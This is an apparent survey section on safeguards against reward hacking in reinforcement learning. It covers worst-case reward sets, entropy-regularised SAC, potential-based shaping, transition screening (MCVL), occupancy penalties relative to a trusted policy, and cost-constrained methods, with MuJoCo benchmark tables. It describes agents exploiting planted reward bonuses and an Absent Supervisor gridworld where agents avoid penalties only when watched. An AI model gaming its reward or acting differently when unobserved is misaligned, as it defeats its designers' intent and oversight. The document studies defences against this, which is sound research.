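A reward-robust method does not need anyone to alter the training reward. The designer defines an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible true rewards and looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\tilde r \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, \tilde r)$$

The worst case is like a game in which an imaginary adversary sees the policy and then picks the reward from a set. The set usually contains every reward within some distance of the training reward $r$, and the choice of distance determines which reward errors the method guards against.

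The simplest worst-case model lets an adversary change the reward for every state and action by up to $\epsilon$. The adversary does the most damage by subtracting $\epsilon$ at every step. In HalfCheetah, this constant change doesn't affect which policy is best, so the robust policy is the ordinary best policy. In Hopper, it cancels part of the healthy bonus, so guarding against reward errors slightly weakens the agent's incentive to avoid falling. Robustness affects behaviour in a useful way only if the adversary has a limited total budget and must choose where to use it.

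### The protection that SAC already has

SAC maximises reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of its policy, where $\alpha$ is the entropy coefficient. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) already presented this objective as equivalent to a worst-case problem over a certain class of rewards. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, describe the class in detail. For a single decision with finitely many actions and $\alpha = 1$, it contains every reward $\tilde r$ with

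$$\log \sum_a \exp\big(r(a) - \tilde r(a)\big) \le \epsilon$$

The exponential makes large reductions expensive. The most that the adversary can take from a policy is $\epsilon - \mathcal{H}(\pi)$, so the worst-case return is

$$\min_{\tilde r} J(\pi, \tilde r) = J(\pi, r) + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - \epsilon$$

Since $\epsilon$ is the same for every policy, the policy with the best worst case also has the highest sum of reward and entropy.

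Eysenbach and Levine use an example with two actions that earn 2 points and 1 point. With a budget of $\epsilon = \log 2$, or about 0.69, the formula gives these values:

| Policy | Return under the training reward | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| The first action 73% of the time | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Each action half the time | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The middle policy is the best possible in the worst case. Against it, the adversary lowers the first reward to 1.62 and the second rises to 1.62, so the agent cannot gain by changing its mix of actions.

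Plain SAC therefore has some protection, though comparisons with safeguards often imply it has none. But the protection is narrow. Eysenbach and Levine describe the set as containing rewards that are "not too much smaller than the original reward function". If the training reward contains a large false bonus, the true reward is *much* smaller in the states where the bonus applies. Removing Ant's planted bonus would use up roughly 4,000 units of budget at every such step. The designer could assume a budget that large, but the guaranteed return would fall by the same amount, making the guarantee worthless. The agent would not become more careful either, because $\epsilon$ lowers every policy's worst case equally.

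In tasks with many steps, the set also depends on the policy, because the adversary's budget is an average over the states that the policy visits. If an ant never reaches the bonus states, reward errors there use no extra budget, so the true reward can lie inside the set and the guarantee can cover that ant. If an ant hacks the reward by regularly collecting the bonus, the true reward lies far outside the set and the guarantee doesn't apply.

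How cautious the agent becomes depends on $\alpha$, and Eysenbach and Levine stress that only relatively large values give robustness. What counts as large depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten without changing $\alpha$ makes entropy matter a tenth as much. Many SAC implementations adjust $\alpha$ automatically to hold entropy near a target, so the degree of protection can change during training. The protection also applies only to the random policy, so if experimenters switch off the randomness for evaluation, the table's first row describes their case.

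Eysenbach and Levine tested reward robustness on four continuous-control tasks from Gym. Standard and entropy-maximising algorithms both did well on the training reward, but only the entropy-maximising ones did well on the worst reward in the set. For a given policy, that reward is $r(s,a) - \log \pi(a|s)$, and its average is reward plus entropy. The test therefore scored all the agents on the quantity that the entropy-maximising ones were trained to maximise. The result confirms the theorem in practice, but it doesn't show that SAC would be robust to a plausible mistake by a reward designer.

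### Different rewards that rank policies identically

An uncertainty set can also contain many rewards whose differences don't matter. The best-known source of such differences is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

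The agent gains reward for moving to a state with higher potential and loses it for moving back. Over an endless episode, these gains and losses cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. No policy can influence its starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

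The rewards can look very different. The HalfCheetah reward is the agent's speed, which is $(x' - x)/0.05$ for a step from position $x$ to $x'$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\Phi(s) = -20x$, shaping changes this reward to $0.2x'$, so the agent gets 0.2 points per step for every metre it is past the starting line. A cheetah running at 5 metres per second gets 5 points on every step under the speed reward, while under the position reward it gets 0.05 points on the first step and 50 on the thousandth. The discounted total over an endless run is 500 in both cases.

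This equality holds for discounted returns, but researchers usually report undiscounted returns over 1,000 steps, which here would be 5,000 and about 25,000. It also requires the potential to count as zero after an episode ends, for example when the robot falls. Suppose $\Phi$ is −10 in every state of Hopper. Shaping then adds 0.1 points per step and 10 points at the fall, and the discounted total is always 10. If the programmer omits the final 10 points, the 0.1 points per step act as an extra healthy bonus and can change the ranking.

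### Removing the redundancy

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove shaped copies of the same reward from the uncertainty set. Their example has one decision between two actions that lead to the same next state. The rewards for these actions, $r_1$ and $r_2$, can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the set is a square. Shaping adds the same number to both rewards, and only the difference $r_1 - r_2$ affects which action is better. The pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.7) both favour the first action by 0.2. Liu and colleagues keep one representative of each difference, which reduces the square to a line. An adversary that searches by noisy trial and error then avoids wasted moves between equivalent rewards.

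The common shift still matters in a worst-case problem because it affects which reward is the worst. If the adversary can choose from the full square, it sets both rewards to 0, and every policy has a worst-case return of 0. If the representatives all have $r_2 = 0$, $r_1$ can fall to −1, so the agent should always take the second action. If the representatives are centred on zero, the agent should take each action half the time. The theorem of Liu and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring the potential to be zero at the start, so that later rewards offset any shift in the current one. Their neural-network version only encourages this condition, with a small penalty.

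The practical method adds a step to PPO before each policy update. It trains a small network on the latest data to represent a potential, and subtracts the resulting shaping term from the reward. The network is trained to make the remaining reward as small as possible, by the same measure that defines the uncertainty set. PPO then trains on this remaining reward, with either an entropy bonus or a penalty on KL divergence from a uniformly random policy. The baseline is PPO with the same bonus or penalty but without the learned potential.

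If the potential is zero at the start, the two versions have the same objective and therefore the same best policy. Any difference in results then reflects how easily PPO finds that policy, not which reward errors it guards against. The argument about wasted effort applies most directly to a small grid world where Liu and colleagues ran an explicit adversary. Removing the redundant directions there clearly raised the worst-case return. The MuJoCo experiments use an entropy bonus or KL penalty instead of an adversary, so they have no adversarial search to make more efficient.

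Those experiments cover five tasks in version 4, with five seeds and 100 evaluation episodes per policy. To test robustness in the four locomotion tasks, Liu and colleagues systematically changed the training reward by adding a random number with a mean of up to 3.5 whenever the reward was zero or negative. The table gives true returns for the entropy version, first with the unaltered training reward and then with a mean shift of 3.

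| Task | PPO, unaltered | Liu and colleagues, unaltered | PPO, shifted | Liu and colleagues, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,905 | 3,215 | 1,187 | 2,288 |
| Walker2d | 2,862 | 3,386 | −260 | −188 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,387 | 1,626 | −314 | −138 |
| Humanoid | 463 | 506 | 379 | 446 |

The new method scored higher in every row. The KL version shows the same pattern, and its largest gain was in the unaltered HalfCheetah, from 1,583 to 3,288. But the same shift creates a different incentive in each task because the tasks have different healthy bonuses.

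HalfCheetah has no healthy bonus, so a cheetah that barely moves earns a true reward just under 0. The shifted reward gives it nearly 3 points per step, about twice what the baseline earned by running in the unaltered task. Both methods ended with a negative true return, which is worse than leaving the motors off.

In Walker2d, the healthy bonus keeps the reward above zero unless the robot moves backwards at about 1 metre per second or more. Both methods produced negative returns, so their robots moved backwards at least that fast on average. Liu and colleagues also used this task to test whether the improvement came from removing the shaping term. As they added the term back in four steps, the return fell steadily from −188 to −260. This supports their explanation, but all five versions had learned to walk backwards.

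In Humanoid, the robot can hardly reach the flaw, because with the healthy bonus of 5 points it would have to move backwards at nearly 4 metres per second to receive the shift. The returns were all close to 500 or below, which means the humanoid typically fell within about 100 steps, or 1.5 seconds, even with the unaltered reward. For Reacher, Liu and colleagues trained on the normal reward and moved the target during testing, which tests adaptation to a new goal rather than the effect of a faulty training reward. With the target moved by 0.1, the entropy versions scored −5.85 and −6.05, a difference well within the margin of error.

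The best evidence for the method comes from Hopper, where it achieved nearly twice the baseline's true return under the shifted reward. Without the proxy returns, it is hard to tell whether the method avoided exploiting the flawed reward or just learned to hop forward sooner.

The entropy baseline's poor results are weak evidence against Eysenbach and Levine's theorem, which guarantees robustness only for relatively large entropy coefficients. Liu and colleagues used coefficients of 0.01 in Hopper and Walker2d and 0.001 in HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Each unit of entropy therefore added at most 0.01 points to the objective, while the reward error was 3 points.

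## What have the safety-oriented methods achieved on these tasks?

Researchers have tried to protect agents from faulty rewards by training them against a worst-case reward, screening the experience they learn from, keeping them close to a trusted policy, and limiting a separately measured cost. Opryshko and colleagues tested screening on MuJoCo tasks with planted flaws. The two main papers on trusted policies use no MuJoCo tasks. Methods that limit a cost have long been tested on MuJoCo robots, but in those tests the agent receives a cost signal that it would not normally get in a reward-hacking test.

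### Screening experience

The screening method of Opryshko and colleagues, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), runs on top of an off-policy algorithm. In the MuJoCo tasks this is TD3. The robot first moves at random, for 30,000 steps in Reacher and 100,000 in Ant and HalfCheetah. These steps train TD3's networks and a reward model $\hat R$, which predicts the reward from the state and action. Every later transition goes through this procedure:

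1. Compare the received reward with the prediction of $\hat R$. If the two nearly agree, store the transition in the replay buffer without further checks.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent and train each for 10,000 updates. One copy has the new transition in every batch, and the other never sees it.
3. Run both resulting policies 100 times in the simulator, for a full episode each time, and score them with the agent's current estimate of return.
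4. If the copy that trained on the transition scores at least as high as the other, store the transition. If it scores lower, discard the transition and restart the episode.

The score of a run with $n$ steps is

$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t \hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

where $Q$ is the critic's prediction of the return after the last step. Both $\hat R$ and $Q$ stay fixed during scoring.

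In Reacher, for example, the target may lie on the hidden button, and the agent then receives 50 unexpected points. The copy that trains on this transition learns to hold its fingertip on the button wherever the target is. The reward model was trained without the 50 points, so it scores behavior only on distance and torque. This copy therefore scores lower than the other copy, and the transition never enters the buffer.

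Several details of the method came from failed attempts. An early version made one copy and compared it with the current agent, but the copy sometimes scored higher just because it had trained for longer. Comparing the policy before and after a single update was also unreliable. The policy changes only once the critic has begun to rate the new behaviour highly, and by then the reward model has learned to do the same. Storing suspicious transitions with a large negative reward made later checks less reliable, because the copies then avoided the hack and left nothing to detect. Opryshko and colleagues ran the last two comparisons in a small gridworld, not in MuJoCo.

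The method comes with a conditional guarantee. If the estimated return of both copies is within $\epsilon$ of their true return, MCVL rejects every transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. It also never rejects one that would raise the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. With exact simulation and enough runs, the error is at most

$$\epsilon = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q$$

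where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the critic. In Ant, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is about 100 times $\epsilon_R$. A reward model that is wrong by up to 1 point per step therefore permits a loss of 200 discounted points for each accepted transition, which is twice what an ant earns by standing still. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real errors to be smaller, because the same estimator scores both copies and much of its error cancels.

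Checking slows training, which took 1.8 times as long as plain TD3 in Reacher, 3.0 times in Ant and 4.2 times in HalfCheetah. Each check involves 20,000 updates, about 2% of a million-step run. If those updates take as long as ordinary ones, the extra time in Ant is enough for only about 100 checks, so nearly all of the million transitions must have entered the buffer unchecked. A check in Ant or HalfCheetah also uses up to 200,000 simulated steps, which do not count towards the million training steps. On a real robot the designer would need a learned simulator instead, and Opryshko and colleagues tried that only in the gridworld.

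### What screening adds to a frozen reward model

Opryshko and colleagues compared MCVL with plain TD3, an oracle agent and a frozen policy, with ten seeds each. All four started from the same pretrained networks and buffer of random motion. In all three MuJoCo tasks, MCVL reached a true return comparable to the oracle's. The frozen policy did much worse, which rules out the possibility that MCVL avoided the hack only by ceasing to learn. In HalfCheetah, MCVL's average return was slightly below the oracle's, though within the margin of error. Opryshko and colleagues suggest that the screen sometimes rejected harmless transitions, or that restarting episodes slowed learning.

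The frozen reward model described earlier, a much simpler safeguard, also matched the oracle's true return in all three tasks and in two of four gridworlds. The reward model stops learning after the random motion, but the policy and critics keep training on its predictions, with no copies, forecasts or rejected transitions.

The planted bonuses don't affect the frozen model, but it must predict rewards for running from data on random motion. This is probably easy in these tasks, because the model receives the robot's forward speed as an input and the standard reward rises in proportion to that speed. Prediction would be harder in a task whose true reward includes something that random motion never reveals.

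The frozen model had weaknesses. In Ant, its agents collected about 2.7 times the proxy return of the MCVL agents, and in one seed the agent exploited errors in the model. The return the model predicted for that agent rose far above anything an ant can earn, while the agent's true return collapsed. In Ant, 3 of the frozen model's 10 seeds ended below the worst oracle seed, compared with 2 for MCVL. In HalfCheetah, 3 of 10 did, compared with 1 for MCVL. Differences this small could easily arise by chance.

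The clearest evidence for screening comes from Absent Supervisor, a gridworld where the shortest path to the goal runs through a punishment cell. The agent loses reward for entering the cell only when a supervisor is present, but the true reward always penalises it. With the frozen model, 9 of 10 seeds did worse than the worst oracle seed, while MCVL stayed at the oracle's level. In the MuJoCo tasks, though, most of the protection seems to come from starting with hack-free data, and the experiments do not show that the elaborate screening adds much.

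The baselines did not include SAC, PPO or TRPO. MCVL controls what enters a replay buffer, and standard PPO and TRPO have none, so the method would need a redesign to work with them. SAC has a buffer and would be a natural second test. Their absence does not weaken the main comparison, because comparing TD3 with and without the safeguard isolates the safeguard's effect better than comparing TD3 with PPO would.

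### Staying near a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy that the designers trust, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. A policy optimised for such a proxy is reward hacking if its true return is lower than the base policy's. This definition specifies which policy to compare against, which the update definition leaves open. If the invented runner's trusted policy is Run, Shuffle counts as a hack even when the agent moved to it directly from Stumble.

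The safeguard limits how far the agent's *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi$ may move from that of the base policy. The occupancy measure is the share of its discounted time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

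A short calculation shows why this distance is the relevant one. Shift and scale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then splits into two parts:

$$R = r R^* + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

$E$ is the part of the proxy that has no correlation with the true reward. Under the base policy it averages 0. A new policy can seek out states where $E$ is high, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average it can reach to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With returns now averaged per step, it follows that

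$$J_{R^*}(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(J_R(\pi) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}\right)$$

The base policy scores 0 on both returns, so any policy that makes the right-hand side positive is guaranteed to improve on it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the original units of the proxy, $\lambda = \sigma_R\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma_R$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, so the penalty is smaller when the proxy is better.

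Language-model training commonly uses a KL penalty on the probabilities of individual actions instead. Laidlaw and colleagues object both to comparing individual actions and to using KL. Small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. In their blood glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time lets glucose drift far outside the healthy range. KL also responds weakly when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does. Suppose a behaviour takes up 1% of the base policy's time and 50% of the new policy's. The KL divergence between the two is 1.6 and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 4.9. If the base policy's share is only 0.01%, KL rises to 3.9, but $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ rises to 50.

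The ratio of the two occupancy measures is unknown in practice, so occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) estimates it from the output of a network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. PPO then learns from the proxy reward minus a penalty that is largest where the base policy rarely goes. The table gives median true returns over five seeds.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
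|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

(For the language model, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, so its last two penalty columns differ only in the divergence.)

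Every agent ended far below its base policy without a penalty, but above it with the occupancy penalty. In the glucose task, the agent with this penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it closed only 11%. These results are for each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true return. A designer who doesn't know the true reward could not choose the strength this way.

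### Guarding against every correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the same idea into a worst-case problem. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who removed shaping terms from PPO's reward.) Their uncertainty set contains every reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, their name for the base policy. The worst reward in this set has an explicit formula, so the method needs no separate adversary. In the normalised units used above, the objective becomes

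$$\max_\pi\; r\,J_R(\pi) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - J_R(\pi)^2}$$

The new term $J_R(\pi)^2$ removes the part of the divergence that the rise in proxy return already accounts for. The penalty is zero if the agent departs from the reference policy only by shifting time towards steps in exact proportion to their proxy reward. With $r = 0.5$, a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations and a divergence of 4, the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees a true gain of 0.54 standard deviations, while the new bound guarantees 1.

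Liu, Sun and Zheng used the same five environments, again with five seeds. Worst-case returns are in standard deviations of reward under the reference policy.

| Setting | True return: reference | True return: ORPO | True return: max–min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
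| Blood glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The max–min method is far ahead in the worst case, which is what it maximises. (The tomato figures leave out states that the reference policy never visited.) ORPO scored higher than the max–min method on the true reward in three of the five settings, though it fell below the reference policy in the pandemic task. A second version of the max–min method, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, did better than the first in both settings where Liu, Sun and Zheng tried it, scoring −675 in traffic and −9.9 in the pandemic task. An average millions of standard deviations below normal suggests that the set includes some rewards no designer would have intended.

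The results depend heavily on $r$, and a designer usually doesn't know what value it should have. In traffic control, Liu, Sun and Zheng tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and seven of them gave a lower true return than the reference policy. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, six of nine did. They picked the value with the best worst-case return, which requires no knowledge of the true reward, and the resulting policy beat the reference policy in all three tasks. They tuned ORPO's penalty with the true reward, so the comparison on true return somewhat favours ORPO.

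### Can a trusted policy hold an agent back too much?

Opryshko and colleagues argue that a penalty strong enough to stop the hack will often stop legitimate improvement too. The invented runner shows how. Suppose the trusted policy is Stumble, with a proxy return of 500, while the faster run that hits the button earns 2,150 and Shuffle earns 2,300. If the fast run is 3 units from Stumble and Shuffle is 4, any $\lambda$ between 150 and 550 ranks the fast run first. If Shuffle is only 2 units away, no $\lambda$ does, because Shuffle then has both the higher proxy return and the smaller penalty.

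They made this calculation in four gridworlds. For each of ten seeds, they trained a frozen, a hacking and an oracle policy and asked whether any $\lambda$ would rank the oracle policy first. They made the policies random in two different ways, since occupancy penalties need policies that overlap. With the square root of the chi-squared divergence, the share of seeds with a suitable $\lambda$ was:

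| Gridworld | Softmax policies | Policies with 5% random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 60% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 40% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 30% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% |

This result supports the general worry, but it is weak evidence against ORPO as an algorithm. The calculation compares three finished policies, and no agent was trained with ORPO. Training could find a fourth policy that improves on the trusted one without hacking, which is all that Laidlaw and colleagues aim for. The result also depends heavily on how the policies are randomised, as Absent Supervisor shows. The trusted policy was the frozen one, and a more competent trusted policy might be closer to the oracle. The calculation also leaves out the max–min objective.

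These results don't come from MuJoCo tasks, so they don't show which approach would do better on the altered Reacher, Ant or HalfCheetah. The results there would probably depend on the choice of trusted policy. An ant's running is very different from random motion, but a slow, steady walk learned from clean rewards might be close enough to a good run and still avoid the hard impacts that trigger the bonus.

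### Obeying a cost limit

With $C$ for the cost and $b$ for the limit on its total, the objective of constrained reinforcement learning is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le b$$

In theory, the trust-region updates of constrained policy optimization (CPO) keep every policy during training close to satisfying the constraint. The practical version relies on approximations that sometimes lead to bad updates, according to *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

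PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian take a simpler route. They subtract the cost from the reward with a weight $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier, and adjust the weight during training:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - b)\big)$$

The policy update is ordinary PPO or TRPO. In an invented example, a robot breaks a speed limit on 75 steps per episode, the cost limit is 25, and each speeding step earns 3 extra points. With $\eta = 0.01$, the penalty weight rises by 0.5 after each batch. The penalty takes about six batches to cancel the extra points, and the robot exceeds the cost limit in the meantime. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) notes that both algorithms use a single multiplier and constrain the *expected* cost, so some episodes can exceed the limit even if the average stays below it.

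OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) became the standard test for such methods. Its three simulated robots must reach goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding hazards. It depended on mujoco-py, and Ji and colleagues rebuilt and extended it for current versions of MuJoCo. They also released a library of 16 algorithms and compared them in 54 environments. Their suite adds velocity tasks, where the familiar MuJoCo robots earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost related to their speed. *CAPSULE* (2026), which tests a new method on these tasks, says the cost applies whenever the robot exceeds a velocity threshold.

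The velocity tasks remain common in recent papers, although the settings vary:

| Paper | Robots in velocity tasks | Cost limit | Constrained methods for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) | Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Swimmer | 25 | FOCOPS, PCPO, IPO and P3O among others |
| *SB-TRPO* (2025) | Hopper, Swimmer | 0 | Ten, including CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO |

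The less familiar names refer to other constrained algorithms that use penalties or project each update back towards the cost limit. If each speeding step adds 1 to the cost, a robot can speed for 25 of 1,000 steps and stay within a limit of 25. A policy that passes this test could fail one with a limit of 0.

A high return can also be a sign of failure in these tasks. In the first paper, FOCOPS and PCPO earned more than the proposed method on Ant and HalfCheetah but had trouble finding a policy within the cost limit. *SB-TRPO* accounts for this by choosing the best method only from those that earn a positive reward and stay safe in at least half of the episodes. Two other recent papers, *CAPSULE* and *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), also use velocity-limited robots. The second uses HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant and Humanoid.

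A good result on a velocity task is not especially impressive. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) notes that these tasks have no obstacles or random elements and that every algorithm it tested learned them well. *Feasible Actor-Critic* calls the speed limit an easier constraint than avoiding obstacles.

### What a cost signal does to a reward-hacking test

The standard reward in a velocity task omits the speed limit, which the designers care about, so plain PPO will exceed it. Although this resembles reward hacking caused by a missing penalty, a constrained agent receives that penalty as a separate signal that is correct and available at every step. The test therefore measures how well the agent trades reward against a known penalty. Whether the agent would notice a flaw that nobody has described to it remains an open question. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, constrained learning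 shifts the difficulty from designing the reward to specifying the constraints.

In the altered Ant, for example, the false bonus is available only above 3.5 metres per second. Giving PPO-Lagrangian a speed limit of 3.5 and a cost limit of 0 would prevent the ant from collecting the bonus, but the experimenter would need to know where the flaw was to choose that speed limit. The constraint would also rule out legitimate running above that speed. An ant at 3.5 metres per second earns at most 4,500 points in an episode, below Gymnasium's reward threshold of 6,000.

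Even this well-aimed constraint would fail with a cost limit of 25 and a cost of 1 per speeding step. The ant could obey it and still earn at least 100,000 reward points by speeding for 25 steps and stamping hard during each one.

### When is the comparison fair?

Every safeguard in this section receives something that a plain algorithm does not.

| Method | Information beyond the proxy reward |
|---|---|
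| Plain TD3, SAC, PPO or TRPO | None |
| Frozen reward model | Early transitions free of hacking |
| MCVL | Early transitions free of hacking, and a simulator for scoring |
| ORPO | A trusted policy, and a penalty strength tuned with the true reward in the published tests |
| Max–min method | A trusted policy, and an assumed correlation |
| CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian | A correct cost at every step, and a limit |

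A safeguard may therefore beat plain PPO because it has extra information rather than because of how it uses that information. Experimenters can test this by giving the same information to the simplest method that can use it. For MCVL, that method was a frozen reward model, and comparing against it removed most of MCVL's apparent advantage in MuJoCo. The comparison between occupancy and action penalties is also fair in this respect, since both use the same base policy.

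The simple alternative to constrained methods is plain PPO trained on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost. For a fair comparison, experimenters would have to tune that multiple as carefully, and with as many trial runs, as the constrained method's own settings. If the simple version does equally well, the constrained method's adjustable multiplier saves tuning effort but adds no safety. *CAPSULE* reports that all its methods used identical rewards, safety specifications and environments, so it compares constrained methods on equal terms.

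## Why do SAC, PPO and TRPO differ for reasons unrelated to safety?

Algorithms that receive the same information can still reach very different returns on these tasks, because they differ in how fast they learn, how their code is written, and how they process and store rewards. Papers on faulty rewards often compare a safeguard built on one algorithm with plain versions of others. Much of the gap in such a comparison can come from these differences rather than from how well each algorithm resists the faulty reward.

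### Returns after one million steps

*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives these average returns on the unmodified tasks (version 4) after 1 million steps, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Algorithm | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2,785 (2,151–3,419) | 4,314 (4,058–4,570) | 10,484 (9,825–11,143) | 3,681 (3,175–4,187) |
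| TD3 | 3,226 (2,911–3,541) | 3,946 (3,654–4,238) | 10,574 (9,677–11,471) | 3,942 (2,912–4,972) |
| PPO | 3,022 (2,633–3,339) | 2,487 (1,907–3,022) | 1,744 (1,523–2,118) | 1,584 (1,360–1,815) |

In HalfCheetah, SAC and TD3 earn about six times as much as PPO. In Hopper, all three intervals overlap.

Several papers share these numbers. The same PPO averages appear in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where they cover ten seeds, and *RN-D* (2026) uses the same TD3 averages as a fixed baseline for its own scores. Reusing published baselines saves computing time, but if the original runs were badly tuned, the comparisons in every paper that copies them are affected.

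PPO's scores in particular vary a lot between papers. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) also trained PPO for 1 million steps, with ten seeds, but on version 5. It reports 4,068 in HalfCheetah, more than twice the figure in the table, although the Farama Foundation lists no change to that task's reward between the two versions. Its PPO scored 1,115 in Ant. In *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026), PPO averaged only 376 on the same version of Ant, well below the 1,000 points or so that an ant earns by standing still. Results also vary in Hopper, where PPO reached 1,470 and SAC 2,928 when Khraishi and Okhrati trained both on version 2 with a public codebase's default settings.

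Figures for TRPO are harder to find. Tianshou's *Benchmark*, published by an open-source reinforcement learning library, covers both TRPO and PPO with ten seeds but doesn't state the task version:

| Algorithm | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,609 | 3,589 | 5,784 | 3,258 |
| TRPO | 2,046 | 3,827 | 4,471 | 2,867 |

These are the best averages reached at any point within 1 million steps. This measure tends to give higher scores than the average at the end of training, so the two tables can't be merged.

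### How the training budget changes the ranking

Comparing algorithms after the same number of steps favours those that reuse data, such as SAC. PPO and TRPO need more steps, but each step takes much less computing time. On Tianshou's hardware, 1 million steps took 5.2 hours with SAC, 24 minutes with PPO and 7 minutes with TRPO. In the time SAC needs for 1 million steps, PPO could run 13 million and TRPO about 45 million. Part of this speed advantage comes from parallel simulation, since PPO ran 64 copies of the task at once and SAC ran one.

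SLM Lab's *Continuous Benchmark*, from another open-source library, gives PPO more steps than SAC. Its results from early 2026 use version 5 and four seeds:

| Task | PPO | PPO's steps | SAC | SAC's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,654 | 4 million | 1,417 | 3 million |
| Walker2d | 4,379 | 10 million | 3,124 | 3 million |
| HalfCheetah | 6,241 | 10 million | 9,815 | 4 million |
| Ant | 2,138 | 10 million | 4,943 | 2 million |

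PPO now leads in Walker2d, where it was far behind after 1 million steps. The extra training only partly explains this. SAC also performed worse here, scoring 3,124 compared with the 4,314 it reached elsewhere with a third of the steps. According to SLM Lab, scores should be 10 to 30% lower on version 5 than on version 4, but the version can't explain SLM Lab's low Hopper results. In *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging*, PPO reached 2,398 on the same version after only 1 million steps.

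That paper also compares two on-policy methods at two training budgets, which shows the effect of the budget more cleanly. After 1 million steps in Humanoid, the proposed method averaged 793 and PPO 671, with overlapping margins of error, so a comparison that ended there would have found the two methods about equally good. After 3 million steps, the averages were 5,180 and 942.

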